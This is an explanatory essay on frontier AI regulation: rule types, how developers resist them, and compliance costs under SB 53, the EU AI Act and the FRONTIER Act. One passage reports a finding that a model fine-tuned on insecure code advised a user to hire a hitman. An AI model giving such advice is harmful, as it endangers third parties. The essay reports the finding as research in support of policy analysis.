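# Prescriptive and performance-based rules for frontier AI, and how developers resist them

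## What kinds of rules can govern frontier AI, and what counts as resistance?

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws, executive orders and codes that governments use to try to limit severe harm from the most capable AI models. Most of it is recent. California enacted a law in 2025, New York and Illinois have also passed laws, the European Union imposes binding duties on companies that supply the largest general-purpose models, and a federal bill is pending in Congress. AI companies have fought some of these measures hard and accepted others with little opposition.

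One common explanation for why companies resist some rules more than others is the form of the rule. On this view, companies will tolerate a duty to publish information, or to reach a safety result by any method they choose, but they resist rules that dictate a method or delay a release. This is plausible but hard to test, because people use the names for different kinds of rule loosely, and because companies' public statements are the easiest evidence of resistance to collect but not very good evidence.

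### Who the rules cover

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Legislators need a more precise definition. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and reserves its heavier duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

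Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that five to ten US companies are at the frontier. They think computing power is a poor way to identify them. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the usual computing threshold. They would instead use features of the company itself, such as its yearly spending on AI research.

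The small number of companies limits what anyone can learn about resistance. There are only five to ten, each with its own products, investors and political allies, so one company's change of position can look like a trend.

### Means or ends, narrow or broad

Four types of rule come up often. A prescriptive rule requires a named test, procedure or safeguard. A performance-based rule sets a result the developer must achieve or a harm it must avoid, but lets the developer choose how. A management-based rule requires the developer to write, follow and update its own plan for managing risk. A disclosure rule requires the developer to publish or report information, without regulating the conduct that the information describes.

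A US National Academies committee was asked to compare "prescriptive" and "performance-based" rules for industries such as pipelines and offshore oil. Its report, *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), found that people used both terms so inconsistently that it instead classified rules by whether they command a means or an end, and whether they target one contributor to the problem ("micro") or the whole problem ("macro"). US car safety rules are mostly micro, with separate standards for lighting, braking and so on. The fuel economy rule is macro because it sets an average for a carmaker's whole fleet, and the carmaker decides how to meet it.

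Together, the two questions give four types of rule, and the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, the chapter that sets out the scheme, has examples of each. "Install this type of valve" requires a narrow means, and most people would call it prescriptive. "Keep sulfur dioxide emissions below this level" sets a narrow end, which is what "performance-based" usually means. "Run a safety management program" requires a broad means and is called a management-based rule. "Keep the workplace free from recognized hazards" sets a broad end. Lawyers call this a general duty, and it often works through penalties or liability after something has gone wrong. Performance-based rules, as defined above, include rules that set either kind of end.

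The committee classified disclosure by its purpose instead of giving it a separate cell. It counted a label meant to inform buyers as a narrow means, and a reporting duty meant to make a company notice and fix its own risks as a broad one.

Two of the committee's warnings apply to AI. A management-based rule requires a company to do the planning and doesn't let it substitute some other way of being safe, but people often call such rules "performance-based" because both kinds leave companies some freedom. "Prescriptive" also tends to sound bad and "performance-based" good, so a company that calls a bill prescriptive may be describing its form or may just dislike it.

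Rules also differ in how specific they are. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a principle ("frontier AI systems should be safe and secure") with a rule that requires developers to test for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. It treats the two as ends of a spectrum, and the right point on it can differ between requirements and change over time. For example, a statute can require a safety plan in one sentence or spend pages specifying what the plan must contain.

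### One risk, four rules

One example is the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The California Legislature counts "expert-level assistance" with such a weapon as a catastrophic risk if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in property damage. The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill from July 2026, has the same casualty and damage figures but refers to assistance "that is not publicly available". Either definition can be used with any of the four types of rule. The sample wordings here are illustrations, not statutory text.

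A prescriptive rule might read: "Before release, run test T under protocol P, and install a filter that blocks requests about the pathogens on list L." The developer runs the test, installs the filter and keeps records, all of which an inspector can confirm quickly. Writing the rule is harder, because the regulator has to know which test tracks real danger, which pathogens belong on the list, and when either is out of date. If T consists of textbook questions but the real obstacle for an attacker is laboratory technique, every developer can comply without making anyone safer.

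A performance-based version might read: "Do not release a model if novices who use it do more than X percent better on harmless stand-in laboratory tasks than novices with only a search engine." The developer could then choose whether to strip pathogen data from the training material, train the model to refuse, watch for suspicious accounts or restrict access. The regulator doesn't need to know which of these works best, but it does need a defensible X and a measurement it trusts. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that regulators can often manage this for AI. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, Coglianese asks how safe is safe enough, and points out that words like "safe" and "fair" are far from anything an inspector could measure. A broader version, "do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of a biological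 attack", avoids the number but leaves the developer guessing what a court would later call unreasonable.

A rule that mandates a test can be prescriptive or performance-based. "Run test T" is prescriptive, since a developer complies by running it, whatever the score. "Score below Y on test T" is performance-based. People often blur the two when they argue about "mandatory testing", but only a rule with a pass mark can block a model for failing.

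Under a management-based rule, the developer itself would have to work out how its models might help a weapon-maker, set the capability level at which it will act, write down what it will do then, follow the plan and review it every year. SB 53 works much like this. It requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, a written account of the severe risks they test for and what they will do about them. The regulator can start without knowing the right test or threshold, but it needs staff who can tell a serious plan from a hollow one. The National Academies list a shortage of such expertise among the main weaknesses of this type of rule.

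A disclosure rule would require the developer to publish, by the day of release, whether it tested the model for help with biological weapons, what it found and whether outsiders took part. The regulator has to know what to ask for and how to catch a false answer, but it doesn't have to know what is safe. A developer with an alarming result could publish it and release the model anyway. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, describes a draft that addressed this possibility by requiring developers to publish their reasons for going ahead if a release would pose a catastrophic risk. A full account of a dangerous biological result might also help an attacker, which limits what a disclosure rule can safely require. SB 53 lets developers redact passages to protect public safety or trade secrets, provided they explain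 the redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

Researchers disagree about which type of rule suits frontier AI best. Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), favor management-based rules because they think AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed designs or uniform performance tests. That argument is stronger for AI as a whole than for a single named danger, and they accept that narrow prescriptive rules can work for well-specified risks. For example, a rule could require chatbots to point users who ask about self-harm to a crisis line. Schuett and colleagues would begin with broad principles under close supervision and add specific rules as knowledge improves. They assume that developers are better placed than regulators to invent safety practices, and that regulators are better at judging those practices than at writing detailed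 rules. They concede that a more rule-heavy approach may be preferable if either assumption is wrong.

### Timing, checking and penalties

Rules of the same type can differ in when the duty applies, who checks compliance and what happens after a breach. The National Academies treat advance approval, inspections, audits and after-the-fact sanctions as enforcement strategies, separate from the design of the rule.

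Timing is the easiest to confuse with type. A prescriptive rule need not delay a release. For example, a government could order a company to encrypt its stored models, or to run a named test within 90 days after launch. A performance-based rule can delay a release for months if the company must first prove the result to an official. A disclosure rule can also be a pre-release requirement, which a developer must meet before it may release a model. SB 53 comes close to this because its transparency report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment. A company can publish the report on launch day, so the report itself need not delay the release.

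The developer, an outside auditor or a government office might check whether a rule is met, but what the checker has to judge matters at least as much as who does the checking. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two outside checks in the FRONTIER Act. Every large frontier developer would need a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own framework. The very largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions were good enough. A company could pass the audit by following a weak framework. The verifier applies a broad performance standard, under which the model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk.

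Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. But someone still has to turn "benefits outweigh risk" into tests and thresholds. Under the bill, prospective verifiers propose the methods and a Commerce Department official approves them.

Penalties vary just as widely. SB 53 carries a civil penalty, which the state attorney general enforces. The FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for defying the order. A company might reasonably fear a disclosure rule with penalties on that scale more than a prescriptive rule with none. Strictness matters too, because a demanding reporting requirement can be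 a greater burden than a light testing requirement.

Real laws combine these kinds of rules. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to have safety protocols (management-based) and be able to shut a model down (prescriptive), and would have barred them from releasing models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe (performance-based), according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The EU's AI Act bans some uses, but Coglianese and Crum see continuous risk management as its core for high-risk systems. For the riskiest general-purpose models, the Act requires developers to evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, according to Schuett and colleagues. An executive order of June 2026 only asked companies for early access to their models, as reported in FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American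 AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

| Law or proposal | Types of rule | Before release | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Management-based, performance-based, prescriptive | Safety protocol, risk assessment, safeguards | Outside auditors, new state board |
| EU AI Act (2024), general-purpose models with systemic risk | Mainly management-based, some disclosure | Evaluation and risk reduction, no government approval | EU AI Office |
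| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Management-based, disclosure | Transparency report, by launch day | State attorney general |
| Executive order (US, June 2026) | Voluntary request | Early access for government | Federal government |
| FRONTIER Act (US bill, July 2026) | Management-based, disclosure, performance-based for the largest | Transparency report, by launch day | Auditors, licensed verifiers |

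A law's place in such a table can change. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and those could turn out loose or highly prescriptive. The bill itself could also change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Representative Trahan, one of its two authors, was reworking the bill and might go ahead without the other, Jay Obernolte.

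### Forms of resistance

Resistance is whatever a developer does to block, weaken, avoid or minimally satisfy a rule. It can take at least seven forms, listed here roughly in the order they become possible as a proposal turns into a working rule.

1. Seeking amendments. The company asks legislators to narrow a duty, delay it or raise the threshold for coverage.
2. Public opposition. It testifies, publishes letters or campaigns against the proposal as a whole.
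3. Campaign spending. The company, its executives or its investors fund candidates and political committees that oppose such rules.
4. Refusal to sign. It turns down a voluntary code, as Meta did with the EU's code for general-purpose AI in 2025.
5. Litigation. It sues to strike down or narrow the rule.
6. Withholding a product. It keeps a model or feature out of the jurisdiction, or launches it there late.
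7. Minimal compliance. It satisfies the wording at the lowest possible cost, for instance by publishing a safety framework too vague to break.

These forms of resistance differ in more than intensity. Withholding a product gives up revenue, while minimal compliance can save money and is far harder to spot. The forms available to a company also depend on the rule. A company can't refuse to sign a statute, and it has little reason to sue over a voluntary code, which it is free to ignore. The absence of lawsuits against such a code is therefore almost no evidence that companies accept it.

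Some of these acts also have innocent explanations. A developer may request an amendment to fix a drafting error or even strengthen the bill, and the request counts as resistance only if the change would make the bill's requirements less demanding. A developer might also launch late in Europe because of privacy law, a shortage of computing power or a missing translation.

### Why public statements are a poor measure

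Public statements take little effort, and companies make them for effect. A developer that could accept a bill has good reason to attack it anyway if doing so might win an amendment. A developer that dislikes a bill can stay silent and let a trade association oppose it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 synopsis of the positions on SB 53 listed two industry groups as opposed, and the California Chamber of Commerce with a coalition of technology associations as "opposed unless amended". It named no individual frontier developer among the opponents. These groups have many members that will never train a frontier model, so their position is weak evidence of what any one developer wanted.

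Support for a rule is just as hard to interpret. According to the California Legislature, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily when it passed SB 53. A company that endorses a duty it already performs shows that the duty adds little burden, and perhaps that it wants its rivals to bear the same burden, but not that it prefers disclosure to other kinds of rules. Developers may also support a federal law because it preempts, or displaces, state laws. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, so a developer might back it mainly to escape stricter state laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, as saying that disclosure and third-party auditing already have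 support from both large developers and safety advocates. He may well be right, but his account doesn't explain which of these motives lies behind the developers' support.

Legislators also change bills before companies object to them. A sponsor who expects a fight over mandatory tests may leave them out, and the lack of opposition then reflects an unrecorded concession. The proposals that companies would oppose most may never reach a committee.

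Actions that make a company spend money or make trade-offs are better evidence, though they have gaps too. Federal lobbying reports show how much a company spent and which bills it worked on, but usually not whether it supported or opposed a given clause. The most useful record is often the line-by-line changes a company asked for. Legislators will grant only a limited number, so the company has to choose between removing a required test, delaying a deadline and reducing a penalty, and that choice shows much more directly what it objects to.

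## Why might the form of a rule change how hard a company fights it?

A company could care a great deal whether a rule dictates the method or leaves it to the developer, even if both versions would make AI models equally safe. The two may differ in how much they cost to interpret and follow, how easily officials can enforce them, and how they affect the company's rivals. If fixed methods suit AI badly, companies have an honest reason to object to rules that require them. But some economists have long argued that established companies often welcome rigid rules.

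### The cost of finding out what the law requires

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished the two by when someone decides what the law requires. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, as in "drive no faster than 55 miles an hour". A court decides what a standard requires afterwards, as in "drive at a reasonable speed". Rules usually take more effort to write because lawmakers have to work out the right answer in advance, while standards usually take more effort to use because drivers have to guess what a court will think reasonable, and then the court has to decide.

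Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards is separate from the one between means and ends. "Score below Y on test T" sets an end, but it is a rule in Kaplow's sense because the developer knows the pass mark beforehand. "Take reasonable care when choosing tests" is about means, but it is a standard.

Suppose a rule costs 10 to write and 1 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs 1 to write and 4 each time. After three uses, each has cost a total of 13. With any more uses, the rule is cheaper overall.

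Every release counts as a use, so even five to ten frontier developers can produce enough uses to make a rule cheaper than a standard. If seven companies each make four releases a year, those 28 uses would cost 38 under the rule and 113 under the standard.

This case for rules is weakest when rules are expensive to write. If the regulator has to do original research to learn which test tracks real danger, writing the rule might cost 100 instead of 10, which would raise the break-even point to 33 uses. If the test is also obsolete within a year, the rule never breaks even, because it costs 128 for the year's 28 releases and the standard costs 113. The number of companies therefore matters less than the number of releases a rule can cover before it needs rewriting.

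The government pays to write a rule, while companies bear much of the cost of using a standard, through lawyers' time and the risk of guessing wrong about what it requires. Based on these costs alone, companies should prefer rules to standards from their first release.

We therefore need a further cost to explain why a company would fight a prescriptive rule, and the obvious candidate is bad fit. If the required test costs 5 to run and the developer learns nothing useful from it, the rule costs the company 6 per release, while the standard costs at most 4. A company may also prefer a standard for a less respectable reason. It knows its own costs and models better than any official does, which helps it in arguments about what "reasonable" means.

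### Starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues offer a way to judge how specific each requirement should be. They first ask how specific it can be, which depends on how well experts understand the risk and whether they know which behavior reduces it. Specificity is more attractive when companies need legal certainty, or when their interests diverge from the public's. They then ask whether the legislature, a regulator or a body that writes voluntary standards should fill in the details. That depends on which has the expertise, how often the details will need updating, whose interests match the law's purpose, and whether the bodies higher up can supervise those below.

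The suitable form of rule depends on the safety practice. Schuett and colleagues think a law could already list the categories of information that developers must report. For rules on preventing misuse, they would avoid naming techniques, since the best ones keep changing. A standards body could instead set a goal, such as a level of resistance to jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety training).

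They would start with principles and add specific rules later, but they don't think every industry follows that path. American nuclear regulators started with specific rules and moved toward principles from the 1990s, after the rules had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and had come to look too burdensome. But the government developed nuclear technology first, so those regulators initially knew more than the industry did, whereas AI companies know more than their regulators.

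A regulator that starts with principles can still demand a lot of companies. Schuett and colleagues suggest that, before deploying a model, developers might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough. They also raise the possibility of regulators working permanently in developers' offices. A company might well find a fixed two-week test less intrusive.

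The advice rests on seven assumptions:

1. Experts understand the risks poorly, and the risks are changing fast.
2. Many safety practices are immature.
3. Frontier developers are best placed to invent better ones.
4. Developers' incentives don't match the public interest.
5. Regulators have limited expertise and information.
6. Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
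7. Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

The assumption that safety practices are immature bears most directly on resistance, because it determines whether an objection to a required test is fair. That assumption has held up. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, as still largely ad hoc, and notes that governments have been unable to say how developers should do it or what result is acceptable. Governments can still write fixed tests. For example, a 2024 Chinese draft standard required models to answer a set percentage of questions from a standard question bank "correctly". But a regulator's ability to specify a test doesn't show that a model that passes it is safe.

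The risks also keep surprising people. Hadfield cites a finding that a model trained further on examples of insecure code wrote insecure code and also advised a user unhappy with their spouse to hire a hitman. A rule written in advance for coding assistants would very likely not have included a test for that kind of advice.

Companies have another reason to resist prescriptive rules if developers are assumed to be the best inventors of safety practices. When the law names a method, a company gains little by finding a better one. The evidence for that assumption is more mixed. Independent red-teamers hired by developers already do some of this work. But outsiders can't afford to build the largest models, and many evaluations need access to a company's models and production process. Part of the developers' advantage therefore comes from controlling access, which a law could change, rather than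 from skill.

Regulators lack information, which makes it harder for them to tell fair objections from self-serving ones. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to tell the government when they trained models above a certain size and to share some test results. When President Trump repealed it in January 2025, the federal government lost one of its few sources of independent knowledge about what companies were building.

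Three of the assumptions are much harder to test. Developers were publishing safety frameworks before California required them, but they chose what to promise, so this may not show that their interests partly overlap with the public's. Schuett and colleagues point to the developers' size and wealth, which makes it plausible that the companies can survive the legal uncertainty of vague rules, but they might still prefer to fight them. Nobody has yet tested in the United States whether regulators are good at judging safety practices, because no federal law gives them that job. The FRONTIER Act would give part of it to licensed verifiers.

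### Why fixed rules fit badly, and why flexible ones are hard to enforce

Coglianese and Crum make the fullest case that fixed rules and uniform tests don't suit AI. They argue that a regulator normally finds a fairly stable class of products that cause known problems for known reasons, then sets a design or a test for all of them. AI doesn't meet these conditions, because the products differ, the same model can serve countless purposes, and a harm can come from the data, the training, the software or a combination.

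A fixed rule can backfire. In one of their examples, a law forbids developers to use any information about race. A model could still learn to discriminate through postal codes, which often correlate with race, and the ban might stop the developer from checking for this.

Their objection to performance tests is narrower. They think it is reasonable to hold an AI-assisted car brake to the same test as any other brake, because everyone knows what a brake is for. A general-purpose model has no single function, so a regulator would struggle to list the outputs that matter, let alone monitor them. The objection is weaker for one defined danger, such as help with a biological weapon, because a regulator can at least describe the bad outcome.

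The usual objection to flexible rules is that they are harder to enforce, and Schuett and colleagues accept this. An inspector can check whether a company followed a specific rule, but has to judge case by case whether its conduct was consistent with a principle, and the company can dispute each judgment. Coglianese and Crum warn that companies may write the required plans only as a formality unless someone audits them. Hadfield goes further and argues that flexible approaches have in practice left AI companies and industry-led standards bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable, with little say for governments.

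Fixed tests don't solve this completely, since companies can game them. Schuett and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose diesel cars passed the official emissions test but polluted far more on the road.

Developers may accept a management-based rule because it fits their work better, or because weak enforcement lets them satisfy it with a hollow plan. Suppose a legislature keeps the flexible duty but adds demanding audits and large fines. Most companies should keep supporting the rule if they mainly wanted freedom over methods, but their support should collapse if they mainly liked the weak enforcement.

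Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed a proposal meant to combine flexibility with real enforcement. The government would set an outcome, for example that a model must not raise the risk of a biological attack above what existing tools allow. Every developer would have to sign up with one of several competing private regulators, licensed by the government, which would turn that outcome into technical requirements and check compliance. A private regulator that was too lenient with its customers could lose its license, which is meant to keep regulators from competing on leniency. Hadfield concedes that the whole scheme depends on the government's ability to supervise the private regulators.

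This arrangement would also make it hard to tell which kind of rule a developer was resisting. The government's rule would be performance-based, but the developer's private regulator might prescribe a detailed list of tests.

### Why established companies may want rigid rules

Work on environmental policy gives reasons to expect companies already in a market to prefer prescriptive rules, although the arguments so far suggest that companies should dislike them, at least when they fit badly. In *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy*, Keohane, Revesz and Stavins (1997) asked why American governments so often chose direct regulation over pollution taxes, which most economists preferred. Part of their answer is that the regulated companies also preferred direct regulation.

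The classic model is from James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock in 1975. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose 100 identical firms each make 10 units at an average cost of $10 and sell them for $10 each, so none earns more than a normal return. The government then imposes a pollution limit that firms can meet only by cutting output to 9 units each. With a tenth less on the market, the price rises to, say, $12, while average cost rises to perhaps $10.50 because the plants are running below their most efficient output. Each firm now makes $1.50 on each of 9 units, or $13.50 in extra profit. The limit raises the firms' profits by restricting output, as an illegal agreement among them would.

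A tax that achieved the same cut would also push up the price, but the firms would owe money on all their remaining pollution, so they would lose money in the short run. They therefore have good reason to prefer the limit to the tax, and may even prefer it to no regulation at all. Yohe, in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, summarizes the political half of the argument, which is that regulated firms prefer direct limits and have the means to press politicians for them. Main and Baird (1976), in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, found an error in a separate part of the analysis, a two-person model of who would prefer equal quotas to a tax.

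The extra profits attract new firms, which eventually compete those profits away unless something blocks their entry. Keohane and colleagues note that American pollution rules have usually been much stricter for new sources than for existing ones, which keeps newcomers out.

There are two problems with applying this to frontier AI. First, Keohane and colleagues use "command-and-control" for both required technologies and emissions limits, and contrast these with taxes and tradable permits. Their argument therefore doesn't show that companies prefer fixed methods to performance targets. Second, a required safety test doesn't limit how much of a service a developer can sell. A cap on the computing power used for training, which Schuett and colleagues mention as one possible fixed rule, would come closer. Even then, frontier AI has a handful of very different companies, not 100 identical firms.

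A related idea, which economists call raising rivals' costs, carries over better. A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Suppose two companies sell similar services, and the price follows the costs of the less efficient one. If a rule adds $1 per unit to the more efficient company's costs and $3 to its rival's, and the rival passes on the full $3, the more efficient company earns $2 more on every unit it still sells.

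Keohane and colleagues report several cases that fit. DuPont and Imperial Chemical Industries, the largest makers of ozone-depleting chemicals, supported a ban on them, largely because they were best able to develop substitutes. When the US government used tradable permits to phase down lead in gasoline, firms with large refineries, which could remove lead fairly cheaply, supported the program, while firms with small refineries fought it.

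In AI, size could have a similar effect. A testing program that costs $20 million a year would take 0.1% of a company's revenue if it earns $20 billion, but 4% if it earns $500 million. Business models matter too. A duty to watch for misuse after release is manageable for a company that runs its models on its own servers, but close to impossible for one that publishes them for anyone to download. Laws can weaken these effects. SB 53 already spares the smallest entrants its heavier duties, which apply only above a revenue threshold.

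But the evidence that companies lobby this way was thin when Keohane and colleagues reviewed it, with almost no direct tests of which policies firms lobbied for. Most studies measured only whether regulation had made firms more valuable, and the results conflicted. One found that a federal cotton-dust rule raised cotton producers' share prices, while a more comprehensive study found the opposite. More direct evidence against the idea came from a study which found that legislators with a paper producer in their district voted against water pollution controls whether or not that producer stood to gain on its competitors. The researchers suggested that companies may oppose a law because they can't predict how officials will implement it. If so, even a company that would probably benefit from a law might fight it.

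### Four predictions

These arguments lead to four different predictions about what companies resist most.

1. *Resistance follows prescriptiveness.* Companies fight rules that fix their methods, because the methods fit badly, discourage better ones, or simply take away control. They should then oppose even a cheap required test, and accept a costlier duty that leaves the method to them. It would count against this prediction if developers accepted named tests without much trouble, or fought a broad duty to take reasonable care just as hard as a detailed code.

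2. *Resistance follows added cost.* Companies care about how much extra they must spend on staff, testing and paperwork, whatever the rule's form. The baseline is what they already do, so a detailed rule that copies current practice should cause little opposition. Fierce opposition to a rule that costs almost nothing would be evidence against this, as would easy acceptance of an expensive one.

3. *Resistance follows official power to delay or block a release.* A late release can mean lost sales and a lost lead over rivals, and a company can't easily plan around a decision that belongs to someone else. Officials might rarely use the power and companies would still fear it. This prediction would be in trouble if developers calmly accepted a licensing system, or fought hardest against rules that gave nobody the power to stop a release.

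4. *Resistance follows the effect on competitors.* Companies that would gain ground under a rule support it, and those that would lose ground oppose it. The industry should therefore split, and the split should match differences in size or business model. If companies with opposite competitive interests lined up on the same side, as the legislators with paper producers in their districts did, that would count against it.

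Most real proposals can't distinguish between the four predictions. A mandatory test that a model must pass before release is prescriptive, costs money, can block a launch and probably hurts some companies more than others. If every developer opposed it, that would be consistent with every prediction except the last.

An unusual kind of rule, one that prescribes little but gives officials a lot of power, would better show why developers resist regulation. Hadfield and two colleagues proposed such a rule in 2023, in the form of a national registry for frontier models. Developers would have to tell the government, in confidence, about a model's size, its training data, the tests they had run and the risks they knew of. They wouldn't have to run any particular test or meet any standard, and Hadfield expects the burden to be modest. But business customers could use only registered models, so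 the government could quickly halt a model's use by suspending its registration. Developers should resist the registry little if they object to prescriptive rules or added costs. If they object to official power, they should fight it hard, or offer to accept the disclosures in exchange for removing the power to suspend.

The amendments companies request can also distinguish the predictions. A company that mainly objects to prescription should ask to choose its own tests, and one worried about cost should ask for fewer tests. A company that fears official power should accept the tests if nobody can delay its release. A company mainly concerned with competition should ask to change who is covered, even if its own duties stay the same.

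## What does compliance cost a frontier developer?

If companies resist rules because rules cost money, they should most strongly oppose the bills that would cost them the most. Testing this requires an estimate of each bill's compliance cost, and nobody has published good ones. Most of the available estimates count staff hours, which are probably one of the smaller costs, and several come from people who wanted a bill to look cheap or expensive.

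A rule can cost a frontier developer money in seven ways. It can take up staff and testing time, require the company to pay outside auditors, delay a release, expose trade secrets, add legal liability, leave the company unsure what the law requires, or conflict with another government's rules.

### Why only the added cost counts

Suppose a developer already spends $18 million testing each model, and a new law requires $20 million of testing. If the law accepts the existing tests, the developer pays an extra $2 million. If the law requires entirely different tests and the developer still wants to run its own, it pays an extra $20 million. Only the extra spending gives it a reason to fight the law, since it would have spent the rest anyway. A prescriptive rule is more likely than a management-based rule to add the larger amount, because a management-based rule lets a company count work it already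 does.

By this measure, SB 53 added little. Anthropic, which supported the bill, said it would formalize what the company and many of its competitors already did. Anthropic had an interest in calling the burden light, but the law's details support its claim. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers can put the required transparency report in a system card, which many already publish with each new model.

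Even when a company already follows a practice voluntarily, a law requiring it takes away the company's freedom to stop. Anthropic used this as an argument for the bill, warning that competition could otherwise push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. A company that expects to want that freedom later could reasonably resist the law, even if complying costs it nothing today. Nobody has estimated how much that freedom is worth in money.

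### Staff and testing

All four types of rule take staff time. A performance-based rule can take the most, because the developer may have to prove a result. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an example in which a safety case must show that the yearly chance of a system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million. Developers could choose their own methods, but the methods for making such an argument were still at an early stage, and nobody yet knew how to show reliably that much more dangerous future systems were safe. Hiring more staff wouldn't quickly solve that, so compliance might mean delay rather than more staff time.

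The most detailed estimate for large models is *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a nonprofit that was arguing for stricter rules at the time. The analysis estimates the cost of complying with a European Parliament draft, the most demanding version then under negotiation. It draws on interviews with experts, published salaries, and compliance costs in industries such as medical devices.

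The Future Society estimated that compliance would cost about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations. This includes €362,500 for staff, assuming five extra people work for three months at San Francisco salaries, about €101,000 for an outside evaluation, and a flat €360,000 for documentation and quality management. For a model trained with a hundred times as much compute, the staff work would take more than five months and the total would rise to about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of the €2 billion cost of building the model.

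Even if The Future Society's estimate was ten times too low, the cost would still be under 1% of the investment in the larger model. But the estimate covers the evaluators' salaries and not any launch delay while a developer waits for them, even though the draft required developers to comply before putting a model on the market. It also doesn't cover the EU's final code for general-purpose AI. The code's comment on cost, as *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports, is that handling the most serious risks "merits significant investment of time and resources". There is no good public estimate of the staff time compliance takes.

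In the United States, the closest official figure comes from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which proposed requiring quarterly reports from developers of advanced models under President Biden's executive order. It estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, notes that trade groups, including the Computer and Communications Industry Association, called this estimate much too low. Their members include companies that would have had to report.

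Will Rinehart, of the American Enterprise Institute think tank, also asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours. Their estimates for the first year ranged from 280 hours (ChatGPT) to 1,140 (Claude). A chatbot's guess is weak evidence, and the companies that make these chatbots were likely to fall under the rule. Official estimates can be poor too. In 2018, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reviewed 200 official paperwork estimates and found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

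Rinehart used chatbots again to estimate the compliance hours for an early version of New York's RAISE Act, which included regular outside audits. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), which argues against the bill, estimates 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At an assumed $200 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to $562,000. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi on the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. Its average revenue per hour that quarter was more than ten times the $562,000 estimate.

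Legislators often vote without an estimate of compliance costs. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 has no dollar estimate of what developers would pay. California did commission an estimate for a set of privacy regulations, and Rinehart reports that one requirement, a risk assessment, was expected to take 120 hours in the first year, or $6,768 per business. But those regulations apply to ordinary companies that handle personal data, so the figure doesn't show what it would cost to assess whether a frontier model could help build a weapon.

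Discussions of the EU's AI Act often cite compliance costs of €400,000 per system or 17% of a system's total cost. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats both figures, as does *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), which argues that costs on this scale tempt companies to obey the letter of the Act while escaping as much of it as they can. Both figures are upper estimates for AI systems in general. For The Future Society's €2 billion model, 17% would be about €340 million, roughly 240 times The Future Society's own estimate, so the percentage doesn't apply to frontier models.

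### Outside auditors and trade secrets

Any type of rule can come with an outside audit, which costs more and requires more access the more the auditor has to judge. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

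No good public price exists for a full audit at any level. The nearest figure is The Future Society's estimate of €101,000 to €410,000 for an outside evaluation of a single model. Academics and nonprofits did most of this work in 2023, so there was no real market price, and The Future Society based its estimate on talks with experts and on comparable industries. A full audit would also cover the company's security, its internal use of models and how it makes decisions. Brundage and colleagues think the supply of auditors has to grow fast. If audits became mandatory before there were enough auditors, fees and waiting times would probably rise.

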